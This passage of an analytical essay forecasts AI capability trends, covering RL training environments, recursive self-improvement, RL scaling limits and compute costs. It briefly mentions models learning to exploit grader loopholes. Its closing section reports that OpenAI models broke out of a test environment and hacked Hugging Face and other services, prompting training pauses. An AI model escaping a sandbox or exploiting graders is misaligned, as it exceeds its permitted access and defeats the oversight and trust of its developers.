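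Greenblatt accepts part of this objection. He writes that advances could peter out, and that the apparent exponential trend might be the early part of a curve that levels off or gets steeper. He expects a steady pace because companies have kept increasing their effort exponentially. This suggests that the trend becomes less trustworthy once effort stops growing at the old rate. If the data theory is right, the supply of relevant data provides a similar warning sign.

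The objection therefore weakens the forecast that progress will stay on trend. But it adds little support for forecasting a jump, which also requires an explanation of why better environments would suddenly have a larger effect than before.

### Are AI companies like a stock market?

The phrase "priced in" suggests a comparison with the efficient-market hypothesis (EMH), the theory that market prices already reflect available information. The usual argument for it is that anyone who notices a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up. A few well-informed investors can be enough to correct a price, provided they have enough money and a way to bet. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* considers investors who expect interest rates to rise, but only assumes that an asset exists for betting on this, because people can dispute whether such bets are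 available at scale.

An AI company that discovers it has neglected environments can't correct this as quickly as an investor can buy a share. It has to hire people, build tasks, find the loopholes and test the result in a training run. One reader of the Redwood Research post was sceptical of market-style arguments because the companies are short of people and of the ability to test ideas. The reader's example was Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive video worlds and might produce game environments cheaply. Greenblatt replied that he mostly had software engineering in mind and didn't think Genie mattered, but he didn't answer the point about markets.

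The comparison with a market is also misleading because expected good news raises a share price today, while an AI model doesn't improve today because its developer expects better environments next month. Only the forecast already includes the improvement. Greenblatt's argument can therefore be right even if AI companies are slow and badly organised, as long as that doesn't change much.

Inefficiency weakens his third premise, because a company that had been too busy to notice an opportunity could gain a lot by moving people to it. Competition limits how long companies can miss such an opportunity, because researchers change employers and companies study each other's models. But if companies corrected a large mistake all at once, progress would rise above the trend.

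### Which years does the line cover?

Greenblatt's argument also holds only if environments improve no faster than they did in the years the forecast is based on. Without figures for earlier years, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the $1 billion plan that Barber and Denain cite is a bigger increase than usual, though it sounds like a sharp one.

The choice of years matters even more for RL as a whole, and it is unclear when RL's effect began. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on the ECI and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also used METR's data but got an earlier date. It repeatedly removed a random fifth of the models and fitted a line with one bend to the rest. The median bend was in late April 2024, almost five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning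 model. Some readers suggested that companies were using RL on checkable tasks by then, for example to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Suppose the speed of progress rose on one of these dates and then stayed at the higher level. If models come out at even intervals and a fraction *s* of the fitted period falls after the change, the slope of the fitted line includes this share of the extra speed:

*s*²(3 − 2*s*)

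The table applies the formula to lines that end with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| Line starts in | METR's doubling time | Growth per year | Share included if the change came in April 2024 | Share included if it came in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | 14% | 7% |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | 60% | 35% |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | 95% | 66% |

METR has tested more models from recent years than from early ones, which would raise the shares for the 2019 line somewhat, but the difference between the lines is still large. A forecast fitted to 2024 and 2025 already builds in most of the extra speed from RL, including whatever part came from better environments, while a forecast fitted from 2019 builds in only a little of it. Progress could therefore run far ahead of the 2019 line without environments improving any faster than they did in 2025. The 2024 line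 may instead be too high, because *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that its pace will slow once RL takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

Greenblatt's own forecast lies between the historical pace and the faster pace of 2025. His figures in August 2025 showed a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He expected 170 days for the next two years, partly because the fast pace of 2025 might have been a one-time bump from o3. Measured in doublings per year, 170 days is only about 40% of the way from the historical pace to that of 2025. If progress had continued at its 2025 pace, it would have been about a quarter faster than he forecast, so his forecast left out part of the recent gain.

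The forecast depends heavily on which trend line is extended. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author soon found her own forecasts much too conservative, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Extending METR's trend since 2024 to the same date, starting from Opus 4.5, gives about 120 hours, or three working weeks.

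## Would AI systems that build their own training environments break the trend?

Any trend line that includes better environments reflects the pace at which people have built them. If models built them instead, that pace could rise with every new model. A company would use its current model to build environments, train a better model in them, and then use that model to build even better environments. This is one form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

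### When does the loop speed up?

Each round of the loop produces a model that is better at building environments but harder to improve, because it has already learned what it can from the easier tasks. Progress speeds up only if the improvement in building environments outweighs the added difficulty of improving the model.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, writes this condition as a ratio:

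R = χ × *a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much one more unit of capability could raise research productivity, χ (between 0 and 1) is the share of that increase that survives the development process, and σ is how much the same unit lowers productivity by using up the easier improvements. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

Suppose each unit of capability could make research 15% more productive, but only 60% of that help is usable because many of the generated environments fail inspection, so the real gain is 9%. If each unit also makes further progress 12% harder, R (the gain divided by the added difficulty) is 0.75, and the pace falls by about a quarter over ten units. If better inspection made 90% of the help usable, the gain would be 13.5%, R would be 1.125, and the pace would rise by about 16% over ten units. The models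 are equally capable in both cases, so Burtsev concludes that self-amplification need not begin at any particular level of capability.

Spending more money speeds up progress, but in Burtsev's simplest model it doesn't change R, so a company can progress quickly even with R below 1. The time an improvement takes to produce a better model also limits growth. If R is 1.5 and this takes six months, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, whatever the company spends.

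The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7, and improvements at each add 0.4 at the other. Their combined R is then 1.1, although neither could get above 1 alone. Burtsev mentions shared software, shared models and researchers who change jobs as possible links between companies. Suppliers that sell the same environments to several companies could be another.

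Progress could run above trend even if R is below 1, as long as models help more than they did in the years the trend line covers and companies keep adding staff and compute. If R is above 1, progress could keep accelerating without those additions.

### Greenblatt's reply and the 24-hour estimate

In a September 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt disagreed with people who expected progress to jump once models could build good environments on their own. He argued that models would substantially help people build mediocre environments well before then, and he saw no particular reason to expect a critical threshold, least of all within a year. He accepted that using models to build environments for training better models could make progress faster than exponential, but he expected the effect to grow gradually and not to show up much in overall progress.

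A commenter asked why the loop played such a small part in Greenblatt's forecast when he also expected "substantial gains" from automating much of the work. Greenblatt's reply is a better argument against a sudden jump than against a slow acceleration, because gradual gains can still be large enough to lift progress above trend.

In a footnote, he guessed when models could mostly build environments themselves, with people only making suggestions. He thought human engineers need a few days to build a high-quality new class of environments, so a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, or three working days. He expected this in "maybe like 3 years", or around September 2028.

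Progress since then suggests an earlier date. In May 2026, METR's 80% time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 3 hours. Three doublings would bring the time horizon to 24 hours around mid-2027 if each took about four months. Even at the 170 days per doubling that Greenblatt expected in 2025, it would reach 24 hours in autumn 2027.

However, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while building an environment involves many judgements about what makes a good one. Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that time horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two to three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Allowing for that moves the forecast four to six months later. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also widening. OpenAI's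 time horizon at 80% success on its real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If building environments is more like that work than like METR's tasks, mid-2027 is too early.

### How a model builds an environment

Models can already generate simple environments in bulk. In Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, the system is called Agent World Model. It starts with the names of 100 popular websites, from which OpenAI's GPT-5 produces 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel service. For each scenario, GPT-5 then does the following:

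1. It writes ten tasks that a user might want done.
2. It designs a database that can hold everything the tasks require and fills it with invented records.
3. It writes the tools that an agent will use to read and change the database. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
4. It writes a check for each task that compares the database before and after an attempt.

The system runs the code for each component. If the code crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. During training, a judging model reads the result of the check along with a record of the attempt and decides whether the agent succeeded.

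GPT-5's work cost about 57 cents per environment, while a hand-built copy of a website costs about $20,000. The generated environments have no screens to click through and no logins, so the two are not equivalent. But at that price, the supply of environments would no longer be a problem if quality didn't matter.

Wang and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments and tested them on three benchmarks for which the environments had not been designed:

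| Model size | BFCLv3 (tool calls) | τ²-bench (customer service) | MCP-Universe (real online tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 54.9% → 64.5% | 15.8% → 22.6% | 6.2% → 6.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | 53.8% → 65.9% | 26.4% → 33.5% | 6.7% → 11.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 61.3% → 70.2% | 36.7% → 39.0% | 8.4% → 12.3% |

Every score rose, but mostly because of gains on easy tasks, which frontier models can already do. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and only 1.1 on those that needed the most.

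The experiment also tests only part of the loop, because GPT-5 built environments for much weaker models. For the loop to continue, a model has to build environments that can improve a model at least as good as itself. There is some sign that this is possible, since many of the generated tasks were difficult for models of roughly GPT-5's level. GPT-5.1 solved only 36% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63%. However, some of the tasks may have been difficult because they were broken.

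### Faults that a test run doesn't reveal

Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 of the environments. GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Many bugs were minor, such as a tool that fails on an unusual input, but GPT-5.1 judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 11.5% impossible.

The small models left 24% to 28% of the tasks unsolved throughout training. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. Some probably are, but if more than a tenth of all tasks are impossible, the impossible ones could make up a large part of those left unsolved.

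Using a better model to build the environments did not eliminate bugs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 built them, 99% of the code ran successfully, compared with 87% for GPT-5. But inspection found bugs in 89% of Claude's environments and 83% of GPT-5's, although Claude's had fewer bugs per environment. The system could detect and correct crashes, but it had no equally simple way to detect a tool that ran but did the wrong thing.

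Grading was unreliable too. When only coded checks graded its attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 60.0% on BFCLv3. It reached 55.5% with only the judging model and 65.9% with both. Wang and colleagues also had models grade the same 100 attempts five times. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict on 9% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18%. A consistent judge can still be wrong, so these figures don't show how often the verdicts were correct.

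### Making the environments harder as the model improves

Tencent's Hunyuan team found in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) that environments generated from scratch become too easy as models get stronger. Its system makes existing command-line environments harder in small steps and introduces each harder generation as training goes on. The later generations were more difficult even for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on them raised the scores of two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, by 14.4 and 18.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This is better evidence for the loop than Agent World Model provides, but the team used the strongest models only to test the environments' difficulty and didn't train them there.

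Other systems use a model's failures to decide what to build next. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, after each round of training, Agent-World has an AI agent look for the environments where the model does worst, then generates tasks aimed at those weaknesses. The model's scores rose with each round. GenEnv also trains the task generator, rewarding it for tasks that the other model solves about half the time. The update from each group of rollouts is strongest at that success rate. The review calls full co-evolution of this kind "still mostly aspirational".

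Most such systems still depend on something outside the training loop to decide what counts as correct. In AZR and R-Zero, one part of the system proposes problems and another solves them, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that both systems use a fixed method to execute or validate answers. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model judges its own answers, but people design the tasks. If a model had to create the tasks, the environment and the grader, the same misunderstanding could affect all three, and no part of the system would reveal it.

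### Why checking is the main obstacle

Greenblatt's 2026 post for Redwood Research reports that models had become surprisingly good at very large software projects when they could easily test the results. A model would write a set of tests, run its program, fix what failed and repeat this until its budget ran out. It often made poor decisions, but few were fatal because the tests exposed them. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on such projects was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, if the projects didn't require new ideas.

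He was unsure whether building RL environments belongs in this group. It isn't easy to verify that an environment is reasonable, and nobody knows how much harm it does if a fairly large share are flawed. A model can quickly test whether the software starts and whether a known solution passes. But to find out whether an environment teaches anything useful, a company has to train a model in it and test that model on other work. A model can run thousands of software tests in a day, but not thousands of training experiments. Smaller experiments use less compute, but their results may not hold for a frontier model.

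The builder also needs good judgement. When Greenblatt tried to automate small research projects, his biggest problem was that the models made poor choices or thought something was good when it wasn't. A model with this weakness might approve a grader with an obvious loophole, and its successor would then learn to exploit it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's test of publicly available models on a closely related job. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The researchers did not consider any of them useful. An evaluation, like an environment, needs realistic tasks and a sound grader, so this counts against models already being able to build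 good environments alone. But a training environment can be useful without being original, whereas researchers need to learn something new from a new evaluation.

If models speed up building environments but not checking them, the time spent on checking limits the total gain. Suppose an environment takes three days to build and three days to check. If a model cut the building time to a few hours, the whole job would take a little over three days instead of six. However fast building becomes, the company can't produce environments more than twice as fast unless it also speeds up checking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

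Builders can avoid part of the problem by starting with something that already has a check. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes systems that deliberately break working software, then use the tests it passed before the damage as the grader. This works well for repairing software, but much office work has no such tests.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors tried to measure the whole loop, in which AI helps with every part of AI research, not just environments. They asked whether this loop could keep progress speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and compute.

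For their estimate, they assume that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both been growing about threefold a year, so 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency. They also estimate that 1% more efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least another 1%, which is about 15% per ECI point (1% ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15%).

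To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. At that rate, the feedback appears too weak to sustain itself. The survey answers are also probably too high, and if the true gain were only twofold, it would be 4.4% per point.

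But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. The threshold is also uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess was that methods improve tenfold a year. At that rate, instead of threefold, the threshold would be about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. However, with compute growing fivefold a year, tenfold progress in methods should raise the ECI by about 25 points a year, far more than the 14 that Epoch AI measures. Threefold progress should raise it by about 18, which is closer.

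The calculation treats data only as a possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues write that researchers are only beginning to learn how to build better RL environments and that AI could help design future ones. If AI did help, one argument against acceleration would be weaker.

### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures suggest that AI's part in their research is growing quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models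 of 2025. All these figures, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, are self-reported, and more code or compute doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

By October, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that estimate is accurate, the feedback could be above Cunningham's threshold. A twelvefold gain is 17% per point if the internal model scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 13% if it scores 20 points above it. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

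METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If so, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help.

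This is the strongest evidence so far that AI assistance can push a company's progress above its earlier trend. It doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because people still direct the research and Anthropic still adds compute. The estimate is also fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work.

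Companies can also be slow to recognise a change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### AI-built environments in frontier training

None of this shows how much of the speed-up came from environments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give competitors a roadmap, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*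 (2026). Better environments might account for a large part of the speed-up, or it might come mostly from faster coding and experiments.

The clearest public example of a large model trained in AI-built environments is DeepSeek's V3.2. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek used an automatic pipeline to create thousands of executable environments for the model in 2025. DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments, so outsiders can't check how many of the environments were faulty. The example also doesn't show how good V3.2 would have been without them. But this kind of automation had begun by 2025, so a trend line that includes that year's models may already reflect a little of its effect.

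## Could the gains from reinforcement learning run out and progress slow?

Better environments help only if RL keeps improving models at a price companies can afford. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in November 2025 that it would soon stop doing so. Others expect a slowdown for different reasons, such as the end of RL's rapid growth from a small base or a shortage of money for compute. Companies have also begun to pause training on purpose.

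### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One shows the score rising with the compute used for RL, and the other shows it rising with inference compute, which the finished model uses to reason about each problem. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the slopes of the two lines.

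Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line therefore means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 more units, and the next equal gain takes another 90.

With 100 times as much inference compute, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. With 100 times as much RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, or 15 points per tenfold increase. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would then take

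60 points ÷ 15 points = 4 tenfold increases = 10,000x

Small changes in the slope change this result a lot. A rise from 33% to 66% is actually 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which gives about 4,300x. A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3 comes closer to Ord's figure, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold.

On this reading, using ten times as much RL compute improves performance about as much as letting a model reason for three times as many tokens. This fits Ord's finding that o3, which OpenAI trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1, could match o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 could also match o3 with about a third of the tokens, but Ord had to assume that RL compute had increased tenfold again. The newer models may also have improved for reasons unrelated to RL.

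Ord then estimated how much more RL compute would match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times as much inference compute would have a similar effect. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would need 1,000,000 times as much compute. For xAI's Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each. This estimate is much less reliable than the 10,000x estimate because it combines two rough conversions.

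### Are models better, or do they just think for longer?

Ord also tried to separate what RL teaches a model from what the model gains by reasoning for longer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model from which Anthropic had probably trained it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34 points higher on a set of hard maths problems, but only 6 points higher when both models used the same number of tokens. The other 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

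A company pays for training once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. If most of the gain from RL depends on longer reasoning, each further gain makes the model more expensive to run, and at some point customers won't pay for it.

Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model's costs can also rise because it is doing bigger tasks. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. If one model does a one-hour task for $5 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $50, both cost 5% of what the person would charge, so this kind of progress can continue. But if the successor needs $50 for a one-hour task that the old model couldn't do, it costs half of what the person would charge, and another tenfold increase would make it more expensive than the person.

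Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the Mathematical Olympiad results. However, he illustrated the argument with invented data. One commenter on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* agreed that only some rises in inference cost are harmless, but doubted that Greenblatt had found the right way to identify them. Greenblatt also warned that METR's data on cost and time horizon don't resolve the question, because they show how an agent performs when it has to stop early, not the best result it could get for a given budget.

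Another reader of the Redwood Research post proposed checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. If they do, models are becoming more expensive relative to the people they would replace, as Ord's argument predicts.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning explains much of the benefit of RL, but argues that the cost doesn't last. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. It adds that RL has let models do some tasks that earlier ones couldn't do with any amount of reasoning.

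Falling prices help customers who can wait, but they do less for frontier progress, because the first model to do something new still does it at the initial price. The real fall may also be smaller than measured, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

### Can better environments steepen the curve?

Ord's slope describes the RL methods and tasks OpenAI had in 2024 and early 2025. Better environments could change the gains from RL in more than one way.

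If a company has run out of useful tasks, buying more tasks lets it spend more compute and move further along the same line. Better tasks could also make each unit of compute more effective, which shifts the line to the left without changing its slope. A steeper line would be the most valuable change. The table shows the difference using Ord's figures.

| | Gain from the next 10x of RL compute | RL compute to go from 20% to 80% |
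|---|---|---|
| Ord's slope | 15 points | 10,000x |
| Every unit of compute counts double | 15 points, after a one-time gain of 4.5 | 5,000x |
| Slope twice as steep | 30 points | 100x |

Better environments could plausibly steepen the line. While RL was cheap, companies could multiply compute much more easily than the number of good tasks. A model that practises the same tasks repeatedly learns things specific to those tasks, so each further round of training improves its scores on other tasks less. If the supply of varied tasks grows along with compute, this loss should shrink.

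But part of the flatness may come from rollouts getting longer, which better environments won't fix. While DeepSeek trained R1, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If length grows this way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps, which alone would halve the slope. Good environments with long, realistic tasks could make this worse, because the model has to write more before it gets a score.

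Experiments suggest that the slope can change. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which performance improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute with one RL method as with GRPO, a widely used method that compares each rollout with the others in its group. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also thinks better and more diverse tasks and environments have probably steepened the curve since o3, partly because OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small share of the cost. This is an informed guess, since no company has published the relevant curves.

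The experiments on environment quality don show whether better environments only shift the curve or also make it steeper. Du and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered tasks only over similar amounts of training, so either could have produced their result. To tell them apart, a company would have to train the same model on good and bad environments at several scales and see whether the gap widens as compute grows. If better environments only shift the curve, companies will have to keep finding new improvements to make up for RL's weak returns.

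### When RL catches up with pretraining

Progress from RL could also slow even if its returns stay the same. Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that RL compute could grow very fast only while it was a small part of the total. Once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can't grow much faster than the whole training budget.

The table shows what a tenfold increase in RL does to total training compute, counting pretraining as 1.

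| RL compute before and after | Total before and after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8x |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5x |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2x |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute is almost free, but the third costs several times as much as all the training the company did before. Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a million-fold by November 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. He expected another tenfold or hundredfold increase to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before cheap growth ended.

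The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 took about four months. If RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI puts at 5x a year, the next tenfold increase would take about 17 months. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, the gains from more RL would arrive about a quarter as fast.

It is unclear how close companies are to this point, because most don't publish the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that it had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining on Grok 4. Kourabi and Patel estimated in the same year that the ratio for Gemini 2.5 Pro was below 5%. In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a page of his Effective Altruism Forum posts, Ord thought RL compute could grow about another tenfold before it equalled pretraining compute, and that companies could afford a further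 tenfold increase after that. He expected only a slight slowdown in the near term.

The ratio of RL to pretraining compute also depends on whether people count computing time or operations. Greenblatt guesses that o3's RL run took as much computing time as GPT-4's pretraining, while Ord reports a widespread belief that o3's RL used far fewer operations than pretraining does. Both could be right, because a model writes its rollouts one token at a time, and chips complete far fewer useful operations per hour that way than in pretraining. RL could therefore occupy all of a company's chips before it uses as many operations as pretraining.

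Companies may go past parity and spend most of their training compute on RL if it teaches valuable skills that models can't learn from text. But each further increase would require more money or compute taken from other work. Better environments would be most useful at that point, because a company that can no longer multiply its RL compute easily has more reason to improve what the model practises on.

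### What a one-time gain would look like

If RL's catch-up caused the fast progress since 2024, progress could return to its old pace when the catch-up ends. METR's figures suggest that time horizons doubled about every seven months on the older trend and about every three and a half months on the recent one. Over two years, the faster pace would produce 6.9 doublings and the slower pace 3.4, so time horizons would end up about 11 times as long at the faster pace.

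The lead in time is

fast period × (slow doubling time ÷ fast doubling time − 1)

which here is 24 × (7 ÷ 3.5 − 1) = 24 months. Progress would be two years ahead of its old schedule and would stay two years ahead. If the fast period had a doubling time of four months instead, the lead would be 18 months.

The next table starts from an invented time horizon of five minutes.

| Doubling time | After two years | After four years |
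|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 54 minutes | 9.7 hours |
| 3.5 months for two years, then 7 | 9.7 hours | 104 hours |
| 3.5 months throughout | 9.7 hours | 1,120 hours |

In the middle row, the same models' progress in year four would be far above the older trend but far below the recent one.

For the first few months, a return to the old pace would look like one or two disappointing releases. Later, the trend line would run parallel to the old one but above it. We would expect the largest slowdown in mathematics and software, where RL on checkable tasks has been concentrated, and little change on tests such as WeirdML V2 that showed no acceleration. If better environments made up for the slower growth of RL compute, progress would stay on the recent trend, and the environments would still have made a large contribution.

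### When compute stops growing so fast

The catch-up affects only RL. A slowdown in total compute would affect pretraining, RL and the experiments that researchers use to find better methods.

The reason to expect a slowdown is cost. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's compute spending is about $50 billion in 2026 and is growing about threefold a year. At that rate it would reach $450 billion in 2028, $1.35 trillion in 2029 and about $4 trillion in 2030. OpenAI could perhaps pay $450 billion if its revenue kept growing quickly, but it is hard to imagine any company paying $4 trillion unless AI had already transformed the economy. Spending growth therefore probably has to slow around 2028 to 2030, and it could slow sooner if investment falls.

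Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows 16-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, only cheaper computation (1.35x) and better methods (4.5x) would remain, and growth would fall to about 6-fold a year. By a rough estimate, that is about two-thirds of the old pace on a logarithmic scale, so a time horizon that had doubled every 170 days would take about 260 days to double.

Methods would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers would have less new compute for experiments and some methods help only in larger runs. If methods improved 3x a year instead of 4.5x, progress would be about half as fast as before.

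If spending stayed flat, better environments would have to multiply effective compute by another 2.6 every year to keep progress on trend, on top of the improvements already included in the 4.5x. A company could afford to buy more environments, but with flat compute, the extra tasks would help less and less.

This kind of slowdown should be the easiest to foresee, because orders for chips and plans for data centres would level off a year or more before the lack of new hardware affected models. Progress would then slow in most areas at once, and at every company short of money, whereas the end of RL's catch-up would mainly affect skills that companies train with RL.

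### Do hand-built environments show that something is missing?

Dwarkesh Patel objects to the environment industry, arguing that companies wouldn't pay for models to practice particular programs if the models could learn on the job as people do. If he is right, RL has a practical limit even while its returns are good. A new employee learns a firm's unusual accounting system in a few weeks at work, but somebody has to build a copy of the system before a model can learn it. Companies will build environments for the most common and valuable work first, so later ones will tend to be useful to fewer customers.

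Dario Amodei replied on Patel's podcast in February 2026. According to Ray Data Co's notes on the episode, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he argued that a programmer's knowledge of a project is mostly in the code, and that a model that can take in a million tokens at once can read a large codebase in seconds. He conceded that what a model learns this way is weaker and shorter-lived than what a person learns at work, but he expected further scaling to close the gap.

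The reply works best for programming, where so much is written down. Also, if a day's work produces 40,000 tokens of useful experience, a million tokens hold only 25 working days, while three years of daily experience would take about 44 million. And much of what an experienced employee knows, such as which customer always pays late, may never have been in a document the model could read.

Cheap, automatically generated environments would weaken Patel's argument in another way. If a model could study a firm's software, build a practice copy overnight and train in it, the firm might not care that people don't learn this way. Agent World Model's environments cost 57 cents each, which suggests that price needn't be an obstacle, but their faults show that quality is still a problem.

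Patel's limit might not appear in capability indexes. In his forum comments, Ord notes that RL works mainly on skills with checkable results that companies care enough to train. He thinks benchmark scores have therefore become a less reliable guide to other skills than they were before reasoning models. A model could keep improving on benchmarks that resemble its training environments while improving slowly at unfamiliar jobs. To detect this, we would need tests of work for which nobody has built an environment, or evidence that customers get much less from new models than we would expect from the scores.

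### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When OpenAI announced the pause in August, its largest planned RL runs were still on hold, although smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the largest run restarted on 28 August.

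OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. Such runs include ordinary RL on coding tasks, in which the model runs commands throughout every rollout. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

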